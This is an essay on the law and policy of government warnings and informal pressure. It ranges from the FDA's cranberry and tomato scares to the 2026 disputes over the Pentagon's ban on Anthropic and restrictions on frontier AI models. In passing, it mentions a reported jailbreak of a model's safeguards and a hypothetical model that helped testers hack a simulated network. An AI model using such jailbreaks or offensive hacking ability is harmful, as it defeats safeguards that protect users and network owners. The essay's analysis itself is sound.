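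*Paul v. Davis* (1976) made such claims much harder to win. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, who had been arrested but not convicted. The court held that damage to reputation alone does not take away liberty or property. It distinguished *McGrath* partly because the listing in that case could also affect government employment. Lawyers call the resulting test "stigma-plus" because the person must lose something more concrete as well as their good name.

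The retailer Sears failed this test in two courts in 1980, after it accused a federal agency of leaking discrimination charges against the company. Sears had not shown that its sales had fallen. The respirator manufacturers did claim lost sales, but they also failed, because the judges considered those losses speculative. A firm has a better argument if the statement also changes its legal position, for example by making it ineligible for government contracts.

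### Damages

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many wrongs by its employees, but it excludes libel, slander, misrepresentation and deceit. The exclusion can also bar claims filed under other names. In a Texas case from 2000, a federal prosecutor's office had falsely announced that several people had been charged or indicted in a fraud investigation. They sued for invasion of privacy and emotional distress instead of libel, but the judge dismissed those claims because they arose from the false statements.

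The act also protects the government from suits over decisions that involve policy discretion. The Chilean grape industry lost a $210 million suit on this ground after FDA wrongly concluded that some grapes contained cyanide. Tomato growers also lost when they sought compensation under the Constitution for a mistaken warning. Suing the official personally rarely helps, because federal officials are generally immune from libel claims over statements they make as part of their jobs.

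The remaining option is to ask Congress for a special payment. After officials said cyclamate sweeteners caused cancer in rats, a hearing officer recommended $6 million for an association of fruit growers. The claims court declined to award it because the officials had acted reasonably on the data they had. Gellhorn thought this kind of relief mainly helped the "powerful and persistent".

### When firms have had some success

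Silver King Mines obtained an injunction. From 1961 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publicised proceedings connected with companies run by K. L. Stoker of Salt Lake City. The first news release accused him and one of the companies of "fraud and deceit". The SEC heard 18 witnesses on its original charges but never ruled on them. It settled three years later, when Stoker accepted a finding that he had helped his brokerage firm fail to file financial reports.

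In *Silver King Mines, Inc. v. Cohen* (1966), a federal judge in Utah found that the SEC had issued its releases automatically, without weighing the public's need for them against the harm to Stoker and his companies, and had used publicity to pressure them. He barred the SEC from publicising its subpoena enforcement suits against them, or its applications for injunctions that a court had not yet granted. It could publicise its own proceedings only if it had reason to believe that they had broken the law and if the public welfare required it. Officials could still answer reporters' questions and hand out public court papers, provided they had not prompted the questions.

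That protection is fairly weak. The judge relied on his general power to issue injunctions rather than the usual route under the Administrative Procedure Act. The case may have had more effect before the judgment. By 1964 the SEC had switched to "bare bones" releases without detailed accusations, and two months before the trial it stopped routinely announcing subpoena lawsuits.

The Stoker ruling is hard to reconcile with the Cinderella ruling, because the SEC and the FTC both issued releases routinely. Judge Robinson took the FTC's uniform practice, which dated from 1918, as a sign that it had not singled out the schools, while the Utah judge took the SEC's routine as proof that nobody had thought about Stoker's case. An agency would therefore be safest with a standing policy and a short written record of why it applied the policy to a particular firm.

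Other firms have made some progress in court on different grounds:

- **Publicity as a sanction.** FDA told the maker of Rembrandt tooth whitener that its gel was an unapproved drug, said it would advise federal agencies not to buy it, and repeated its view to the press. In 1992 a judge refused to dismiss the firm's suit, because FDA might have been using publicity to coerce it. ACUS found no evidence that the firm later won.
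- **False statements.** Kevin Trudeau, who sold products through television infomercials, sued over an FTC press release about his settlement. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington compared the release with the settlement and concluded that it would not mislead a reasonable reader. Trudeau lost, but the judges had at least considered whether the statement was accurate.
- **Statements outside an agency's authority.** In 1989 a judge held that CPSC had broken its own statute when it called a company's clown dolls banned and hazardous before making a final decision. He still refused to order a retraction. The release contained no misstatements, and he thought that another announcement might further damage the product's name.
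- **Prejudging a case.** Cinderella's schools returned to court after the FTC ruled against them. In 1970 the appeals court threw out the FTC's order because its chairman had given a speech that appeared to prejudge the case. This entitled the schools to a new decision without him, but it did nothing about the publicity.

### Proposals for better control

Gellhorn wanted agencies to be the main check on their own publicity, since courts usually act after the damage is done. He thought that before naming a firm, an agency should ask whether it has the authority to do so, whether the public needs the information, whether something less harmful would work, whether the information is accurate, and how much undeserved harm it might cause. He also wanted Congress to expressly authorize courts to review agency publicity. Victims would be able to claim compensation for statements about them that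 were materially wrong, substantially misleading or clearly excessive.

In its 1973 recommendation, ACUS adopted much of his advice to agencies but did not call for new powers of review or for compensation. It asked agencies to publish their rules on publicity, stick to factual language, and say prominently when an accusation was untested. It also asked them to give firms advance notice where practicable and to correct mistakes through the same channels as the original statement.

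*Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (Cortez 2011) reports that most agencies never adopted such standards. Cortez later wrote that FDA and the FTC were the most notable exceptions. Some other agencies had informal internal policies, but firms couldn't read them and so could hardly hold the agencies to them.

Cortez thought the problem had grown since 1973. Agencies with tight budgets had more reason to use publicity, social media encouraged short, easily misread announcements, and share prices could fall at the first news of an investigation. He proposed that Congress treat publicity used as a sanction as final agency action, so courts could review it for abuse of discretion. In return, Congress would strengthen agencies' formal enforcement powers if necessary.

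His second study for ACUS led to a broad draft, *Agency Information Dissemination in the Internet Era* (2015). Under the draft, agencies would generally not publicise a preliminary investigation until they had reached a formal internal conclusion, unless a statute or the public interest justified it. They would also extend their policies to social media and set up a way for firms to object. ACUS instead adopted a much narrower recommendation, *Consumer Complaint Databases* (2016). Under it, agencies that publish complaints should explain where the complaints came from and whether anyone has verified them, let firms respond or request corrections, and consider privacy. That left the 1973 text as the main advice on warnings and press releases.

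The usual objection to more review is that it would delay or discourage urgent warnings. In the grape case, the judges feared that large damages would make FDA hesitate the next time. In 1980 another judge refused to stop FDA from publicising a problem with a drug, because even a small risk of death outweighed the manufacturer's loss.

The need for fast warnings is a good reason not to let firms block them in advance, but a weaker reason to refuse review afterwards. As Gellhorn pointed out, a court could order a correction, or a change in an agency's procedures, without interrupting a recall. Later review could still make officials too cautious if they had to answer in court for false alarms but not for failing to warn. The prospect of damages would make them more cautious still. Letting agencies publish at once and requiring them to defend their evidence later, without paying damages for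 honest mistakes, would probably keep most of the benefit of a fast warning.

### The same wine scandal in Germany

In 1985 officials discovered diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, in Austrian wine. The American importer Banfi recalled 1.3 million cases after a federal warning, and the US claims court later refused it compensation. In Germany, the health ministry published a list of contaminated wines and their bottlers, and some of the bottlers challenged the list in the Federal Constitutional Court.

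The bottlers lost as well. In its *Glycol* decision (2002), the court held that the freedom to carry on a business does not protect a firm from accurate and objective official information about its goods, as long as the subject falls within the government's responsibilities. The ministry did not need a specific statute. But the government may not keep spreading information once it knows the information is wrong, or use information in place of a formal measure that would need a statute. This second limit is close to Gellhorn's argument about sanctions. The outcome resembles that of the American cases, but the German court decided when the government may speak, rather than whether a statement was final enough to review.

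EU food law requires authorities to inform the public when food may be a health risk. In *Berger* (C-636/11, 2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that national law could also allow them to name a business whose food was unfit to eat but not necessarily a danger to health. Bavarian officials had named a game-meat business on those grounds. The case arose from a claim for damages against Bavaria, the kind of claim that US law mostly rules out.

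### An accurate report about an AI model

Suppose no statute governs publicity by a US AI testing body. The body reports that a model already on sale helped its testers break into a simulated company network in 60 of 100 attempts. The result is correct, and publishing it broke no promise of confidentiality. A bank cancels a $30 million contract, and the developer sues.

The developer might first argue that the body had no authority to publish. *Cinderella* gives the body only limited help, because the FTC's statute had a publicity clause. But a body created to test models probably has implied authority to report its results. After the ivermectin case, publishing the results would be safer than telling banks to stop using the model.

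The developer would most likely lose in court. The report would probably not be a final agency action because, even if the testing is complete, the developer can still sell the model and the bank left by its own choice. The lost contract is more than a loss of reputation, but a private customer's decision does not change the developer's legal status. The Tort Claims Act would probably rule out damages. The developer could request a correction under the Information Quality Act, since a technical report is not a press release, but it has no error to identify.

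The body would find its case harder to defend if its emails showed that it had published only because the developer refused to delay the model. A judge could read them as evidence of an intent to penalise, so the record that makes the body's threat credible could also help a developer in court. Free-speech law may separately limit the threat itself. A policy of publishing every result above a stated severity, with a note of any repair, would reduce the body's legal risk.

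The body would take a larger risk if it also advised federal agencies to stop buying the model. The developer could then compare itself to the tooth-whitener manufacturer and argue that the report threatened its access to government contracts as well as its reputation.

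## When government pressure becomes unlawful coercion

Jawboning is informal government pressure on private parties through statements, requests or threats. The 1971 telegrams about dividends were jawboning, and so is a private hint that a bad test result may become public. Most jawboning is legal, but the First Amendment prohibits officials from coercing people to stop speaking, rather than persuading them.

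Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a government body can unlawfully coerce firms even if it has no power to punish anyone itself. Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from objectionable books. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it disliked, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it recommended prosecutions to the attorney general. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the books, four publishers sued, and the court held the scheme unconstitutional.

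### Four factors

The leading modern case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider doing business with gun groups. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had also privately offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency over unrelated violations if it cut its ties with such groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would be unlawful if true, although Vullo was free to criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts weigh four factors, none of them decisive alone:

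- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the listener
- whether the listener took the statement as a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

The NRA got little from its victory. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Officials often press a company that the speaker depends on, as Vullo allegedly did. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), an Illinois sheriff who wanted to shut down the adult section of a classified advertising site wrote to Visa and MasterCard, citing the law on money laundering and asking them to stop handling the site's payments. Both dropped the site within days. An appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop, even though he had no authority over card companies. Like the shops that dropped weighted sleep sacks, the card companies had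 little reason to resist. The sheriff's office had also told Visa that the tone of an upcoming press conference would depend on its answer, so the threat of bad publicity was part of the pressure.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made coercion cases harder to bring. Federal officials had pressed social media platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. Two states and five users sued, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing, because they could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

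Unlawful pressure can still work if its targets would rather not sue. In 2025 President Trump issued orders against several law firms. The order against Perkins Coie required agencies to make government contractors disclose any business with the firm, and a federal judge struck it down that May. Three other firms sued and won in the trial courts. Nine firms instead promised a total of about $940 million in free legal work to escape or avoid such orders.

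### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

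Although the threat was explicit and large, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge treated the case as retaliation, which punishes past speech, whereas the jawboning cases mostly concern threats meant to suppress speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government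 could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

The judge thought it could not. The usage limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and officials raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. In a memo, the Pentagon justified the designation partly by citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge also cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business dealings cannot involve speech.

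On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. The statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, even without hostile intent, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms rather than the company's advocacy. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had already questioned in March whether advocacy was the motive.

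The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the Pentagon's decision to keep negotiating after Anthropic's public criticism. The Washington court took it as a sign that officials did not mind the criticism, while the California court took it as a sign that they did not really fear the company. The California court's reading seems stronger, because an agency that had no objection to the press coverage would hardly have listed it as a reason in the memo. But the two sides really did disagree about the usage limits, and the Pentagon might well have stopped buying Claude over them even if Amodei had said nothing in public.

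The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with the California decision (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Its ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not extend the ban to the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

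### Is releasing a model speech?

The First Amendment protects speech, not products in general. An official who coerces a firm into withdrawing a kettle may exceed his authority but does not violate the firm's freedom of speech. A developer that relies on the jawboning cases must therefore show that the government was targeting its speech.

The Anthropic litigation does not settle whether a model qualifies. The California ruling protected the company's public statements about how the government should use AI. The judge expressly declined to decide whether the government had also discriminated against the content or viewpoint of the company's speech.

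Older software cases give developers some help. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export controls that kept him from posting encryption programs online, and an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the output of a chatbot's model as speech.

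These rulings suggest that the reason for the pressure will matter a great deal. The developer's free-speech claim is weak if an official wants a model delayed because it helps people break into networks, since he is objecting to a function. The claim is much stronger if he wants the model to give different answers about the President. Publishing a model's files for anyone to study is also closer to what the professor did than selling access to a model on the developer's own servers is.

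### Where three kinds of pressure fall

Suppose a government body finds that a model is very good at hacking. It could publish an accurate test result. An official could instead tell the cloud companies that host the model to drop it, while mentioning their government contracts. Or an official could privately ask the developer to delay the release, without mentioning any consequences.

| Factor | Publishing the result | Telling hosts to drop the model | Asking for a delay |
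|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Factual, with no demand | An instruction | A polite request |
| Power over the listener | None, for a testing body | Control over contracts | Depends on who asks |
| Taken as a threat | Unlikely | Very likely | Depends on recent events |
| Consequences mentioned | None | Loss of contracts | None |
| Likely view of a court | Lawful | Coercion | Persuasion, unless the context implies a threat |

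Publishing the result is the safest of these because the body asks for nothing. The law is less clear if the body first warns the developer that it will publish unless the developer fixes the problem. The developer could cite *Backpage*, where a threatened press conference was part of the pressure. But the sheriff in that case also hinted at criminal liability and wanted to suppress advertisements, so a body that asks only for a safety repair has a much stronger case.

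The message to the cloud hosts looks most like *Vullo* and *Backpage*. A host may earn far more from the government than from one developer. The developer would still have to show that the hosts acted because of the official rather than their own fear of liability, and that the official was targeting the developer's speech. If the free-speech claim failed, the developer could argue that the official had no authority to give the instruction. That argument succeeded for Anthropic in California, where the judge held that Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company went beyond the statute.

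A private request is harder to classify, because a threat can be implied. A testing body with no power over releases can ask a firm for a delay with little legal risk, but the same request may sound like a threat if it comes from an office that has just forced one of the firm's competitors to withdraw its models.

### The directive and the request of June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was a version for the public with extra safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer from both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos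 5* described the order as the first known US use of export control authority of its kind.

The order came after Amazon's chief executive passed on a company researcher's report of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which it said other public models could also do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no test that would let outsiders check the company's account.

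The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls usually apply to things that cross a border, but Mythos and Fable stayed on Anthropic's servers and customers used them remotely. Whether existing law clearly covers such access is still open to debate, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 26 June, Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on future model releases, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

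Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer.

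The directive was a formal order, so the main legal question was whether Commerce had the power to issue it. The OpenAI request is much closer to jawboning. The published accounts contain no stated threat, but Commerce had shown two weeks earlier what the government could do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman the day before news of the request broke. A court might find an implied threat, but it would also have to consider that OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, and that officials were worried about the model's hacking abilities rather than anything it said.

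Both measures worked without a published finding. Neither company was responding to customers frightened by a government warning, so the events of June 2026 are poor evidence that public warnings influence AI developers. They do suggest that a testing body could instead pass a bad result privately to an office with legal power. Developers would then take the body's requests more seriously, but a court would also be more likely to see them as threats.

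### Is the US review process voluntary?

Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order to create a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before release. The order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The process did not yet exist when officials approached OpenAI.

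The White House maintained that it does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. But people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the government would have to approve the lists of partners who receive the most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Lutnick's wording also does not support the White House's account. When the controls on Anthropic ended, he wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

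Critics objected to the lack of rules as much as to the pressure. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety, thought it appropriate for the government to recall dangerous models, but called its approach to Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless" (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Altman supported extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers". In August the administration told a few companies that it would not publish its review framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" (Semafor, 2026, *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

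The developers did want some of this cooperation. In May, company sources said they hoped to get defensive tools to security teams faster, but also needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The second motive casts doubt on how voluntary the cooperation was. The process is formally voluntary, but a developer that had watched Anthropic lose its best models for 18 days could reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse. The best evidence that developers are free to refuse would be a case in which one declined a request, released its model anyway, and suffered no retaliation.

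## Warnings that turned out to be wrong

An agency can follow every legal rule on publicity and still warn people about a product that was safe. The phrase "false alarm" covers at least four different situations:

- **The fact was wrong.** On 29 October 1971 FDA warned that canned green beans from Stokely-Van Camp might cause botulism, after a boy who had eaten them tested positive. Antibiotics he had taken for a cold had caused the result, Gellhorn reports, and FDA withdrew the warning three days later.
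- **The fact was right, but about another product.** Officials detect a real outbreak and blame the wrong food.
- **The risk was real but overstated.** A chemical may cause harm only at doses that nobody eats.
- **The warning was reasonable, but later evidence overturned it.** FDA's warning about the anti-smoking drug varenicline, which it scaled back after a large trial, is an example.

A warning that was reasonable given what the agency knew at the time can still name the wrong product. The mistakes need different remedies, because repeating the boy's test would probably have produced the same wrong result, while testing the beans might have cleared them.

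### Cranberries before Thanksgiving

On 9 November 1959 Arthur Flemming, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, urged Americans not to buy cranberries from Washington and Oregon because they might contain aminotriazole, a weed killer that had given laboratory rats thyroid cancer. Flemming had no evidence against cranberries from other states, but he would not call them safe, and he told a reporter he would not eat any at Thanksgiving. People buy cranberries mainly for the holidays, and almost the whole crop went unsold.

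The FDA cleared 33.6 million pounds of cranberries and seized about 300,000, so less than 1% of what it tested was contaminated. The scientist who had run the rat experiments said a person would have to eat 15,000 pounds of contaminated berries a day for many years to be harmed. He worked for a chemical company, American Cyanamid, and was hardly neutral, but even if his estimate was 1,000 times too high, the dose would still be 15 pounds a day.

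By the end of the year, the industry had a surplus worth about $21.5 million. The government lent some growers money, then paid 1,215 growers about $8.5 million for 1.13 million barrels. The growers also sold nearly half of those barrels. Gellhorn thought the FDA should have seized the contaminated lots instead, since the industry was already cooperating.

### Tomatoes and cucumbers

In May 2008, people in New Mexico and Texas fell ill with a rare strain of Salmonella. Federal investigators interviewed patients and found a strong statistical link with raw tomatoes. The FDA first warned consumers in those two states, then on 7 June, with 145 cases in 16 states, told the whole country to avoid certain types of raw red tomato. Over the next month, investigators traced the outbreak to jalapeño and serrano peppers from Mexico, and the FDA withdrew the warning. *Agency Publicity in the Internet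 Era* (Cortez 2015) cites an estimate that the mistake cost the tomato industry $200 million.

People often eat jalapeños and tomatoes in the same salsa, which may be why the interviews pointed to tomatoes. Because the warning named the wrong food, people kept eating the peppers. By the time FDA withdrew the warning, officials had linked 1,220 infections to the outbreak. Nobody can say how many of these an accurate warning would have prevented, because some people were infected before anyone could have identified the source.

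Seaside Farm, a South Carolina grower, was harvesting tomatoes while the warning was in force. FDA's notice listed South Carolina among the places whose tomatoes had no link to the outbreak, but neither the media nor FDA officials mentioned this when they discussed the notice. The farm sued for just over $15 million, arguing that FDA had not tested any tomatoes before issuing the warning and that no tomato in the country ever tested positive for the strain.

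A federal appeals court ruled against the farm in December 2016 because the Federal Tort Claims Act protects policy decisions even if officials abuse their discretion. Wilkinson wrote for the court in *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States of America* (2016) that no statute or FDA manual required the agency to test tomatoes first or follow a fixed procedure. The growers who sought compensation under the Constitution lost partly because FDA had only provided information and not banned any tomatoes, according to Harvard Law School's *Seeing Red* (2016).

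Hamburg's health officials made a similar mistake in May 2011, when they blamed Spanish cucumbers for an outbreak of E. coli that made 4,075 people ill and killed 50. The cucumbers did carry E. coli, but not the strain that infected the patients, which came from fenugreek sprouts. Food Safety News (2015) put the losses of Spanish growers at perhaps $200 million a week. The officials could have announced that they had found E. coli on cucumbers but had not yet matched it to the patients' strain. Shoppers would still have avoided cucumbers for a few days, but they would have had more reason to be careful about other foods.

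The scare spread to other vegetables and other countries. Willis reported in *Ministers tell Brussels to increase E. coli aid pledge* that producers were losing an estimated €417 million a week. The EU first offered €150 million and then agreed to pay €227 million, of which Spain received almost €71 million and Poland €46.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *E.coli* (2011). The total would cover about four days of losses at the estimated rate. The Hungarian government explained that growers received half the average price of their vegetables from earlier years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 585/2011* (2011) based the aid on a "sudden loss of consumer confidence", so growers did not have to prove that anybody was at fault.

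Frunet, a cooperative in Málaga that Hamburg had named, also sued the city. A Hamburg court ruled in 2015 that it deserved compensation. Two years later the city settled with Frunet and a second Spanish company, paying each a mid-six-figure sum in euros. Frunet had reportedly asked for almost €2.3 million.

### When the danger was real and the firm still collapsed

In July 1971 a New York man died of botulism after eating a can of Bon Vivant vichyssoise, a cold potato soup, and his wife became seriously ill. The FDA recalled the 6,444 cans from the same batch. Inspectors then found many swollen cans among the company's other soups, and the FDA extended the recall to all Bon Vivant products. The company filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. Only five cans, all from the original batch, proved to contain botulinum toxin.

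That August, Campbell found the same toxin in one of its own soups and recalled 4,799 cans. The recall cost $5 million, but Campbell's reputation barely suffered, largely because FDA praised its cooperation. Some critics suspected that FDA had made an example of Bon Vivant, a small family firm. FDA's commissioner replied that the company had a faulty can sealer, a cooker that undercooked, and records too poor to show which cans were affected. Campbell's records were reliable, so FDA could limit the recall to certain products.

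In March 2016 a sample of pork belly from a Bavarian sausage and ham maker contained 190,000 listeria bacteria per gram, against a legal limit of 100. In May German health authorities linked the strain to more than 75 illnesses since 2012, and five of the firm's other products tested positive, though none above the limit. The Bavarian government warned the public about all the firm's ham and sausages. That afternoon the firm asked a court to stop the warning. It lost the same day and was insolvent by September.

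The firm's administrator claimed €10.7 million from Bavaria because the warning had included some sausages that were safe. The firm had reheated these inside their packaging, which kills listeria. An appeals court held Bavaria liable for two-thirds of the damage caused by including them. In *Urteil III ZR 24/23* (2024), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, set that ruling aside and sent the case back. It held that officials had no duty to investigate whether some products were safe unless they knew, or should have known, about the reheating, because food companies have a duty to cooperate and the firm could have told officials about it.

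A firm's collapse is poor evidence that a warning was wrong. The firm may have collapsed because the warning covered too many products or because the firm depended on one brand name.

### Acetaminophen and autism

On 22 September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol (acetaminophen, known in Europe as paracetamol), saying it would raise their babies' risk of autism. The FDA's letter to doctors was much milder. It asked them to "consider minimizing" the drug for routine low-grade fevers and described it as the safest over-the-counter alternative in pregnancy, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA to tweak Tylenol safety label*. Neergaard (2025) reported in *FDA asks doctors to minimize Tylenol in pregnancy* that the FDA also acknowledged that a causal relationship "has not been established".

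*Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* cites a review of 46 studies, most of which found an association between taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy and later developmental problems in the child. But women take acetaminophen because they have a fever or are in pain, and the illness itself may affect the baby. Parents also pass on genes that affect the risk of autism. Researchers can remove much of this distortion by comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. Ahlqvist and colleagues did so in a 2024 study of about 2.5 million Swedish children, and the small association they had found across the whole population disappeared.

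*Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, counts that study among the best evidence available and concludes that the announcement misrepresented the science. Another review, *Acetaminophen and pregnancy*, takes the concern more seriously, arguing that many earlier studies were too small to detect subtle effects or followed children too briefly. A small effect is still possible, and a cautious letter about mild fevers may turn out to be defensible. But the evidence did not justify the president's certainty, whatever later studies find.

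Hospitals changed their practice within days. According to HealthDay, Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett used 88,857 emergency visits by pregnant women to compare prescribing after the briefing with the earlier trend. Acetaminophen orders were 16% below the expected level in the first month and about 10% below over the 11 weeks studied. Michigan Public's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026) reports that orders did not change for similar women who were not pregnant, which makes it much more likely that the briefing caused the drop. The study did not measure whether the women or their babies were worse off. Children's prescriptions for leucovorin, which officials had promoted as an autism treatment, rose 71% above the expected level, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026).

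Shares in Kenvue, Tylenol's maker, fell more than 5% on the day of the announcement (Rogelberg, *Tylenol-maker Kenvue's stock has lost a quarter of its value*, 2025). By 1 October they had fallen 22% in a month (Fortune, 2025). In November Kimberly-Clark agreed to buy the company for 46% more than its latest share price, in a deal that valued it at $48.7 billion (Bloomberg, *Kimberly-Clark Tanks on Deal to Buy Tylenol Maker Kenvue*, 2025). Kenvue (2026) reported that its sales in the second quarter of 2026 were 3% higher than a year earlier, but that figure covers all its brands, so Tylenol could still have lost customers.

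### What a false alarm costs the agency

Agencies seldom pay compensation for their own mistakes. The Agriculture Department compensated the cranberry growers, although the warning came from Flemming, who ran a different department. The EU paid nearly all the compensation for a scare that Hamburg had made worse. The US government paid no damages over the tomato warning, though it had to do some legal work, including producing more than 25,000 pages of documents for Seaside Farm's lawyers.

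More seriously, an agency that issues wrong warnings can lose legal power. According to Cortez, a series of inaccurate safety warnings by CPSC led Congress to amend the agency's statute in 1981, and CPSC still works under tighter limits on publicity than FDA.

An agency may also lose the public's trust, so that people who have heard false alarms ignore the next warning (the "cry wolf" effect). The best evidence comes from weather warnings. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that more people died in tornadoes in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Dow and Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), surveyed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier unnecessary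 evacuations had little influence on whether they left.

One plausible explanation is that tornado warnings are frequent and brief, so people learn from the pattern, whereas evacuation orders are rare and people judge each storm separately. Warnings about AI models would also be rare, but their main readers would be business customers and journalists, who would probably remember a mistake, and the developer would remind them of it.

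The mistaken cranberry warning seems to have increased FDA's leverage. Food companies had seen the damage a public announcement could do, and Gellhorn thought the threat of another one helped FDA obtain voluntary recalls from then on. Recalls rose from fewer than 100 products a year to about 1,400 in 1970, though FDA had also begun using them for minor violations. A mistaken warning can increase an agency's leverage if it leads firms to expect a large loss from being named. This would stop working if firms came to believe that FDA might name them no matter how careful they were.

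### Why most warnings about a rare danger can be wrong

Even a fairly good test produces many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 AI models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it flags 4 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so only about 30% of the warnings are right.

A testing body could run a second test with the same error rates. The result depends on which rule it follows and on whether the two tests make their mistakes independently:

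| Rule for warning | Dangerous models flagged (of 5) | Harmless models flagged (of 95) | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Both tests must flag the model | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Either test is enough | 4.8 | 18.05 | 21% |
| Both must flag it, but half the first test's false alarms always recur | 3.2 | about 5.2 | 38% |

Requiring both tests to flag a model removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the body misses 1.8 dangerous models instead of one. The last row shows how much this result depends on the tests being independent. If both use the same flawed task, the second mostly repeats the first one's mistakes, as a second test on the boy with botulism symptoms might have done.

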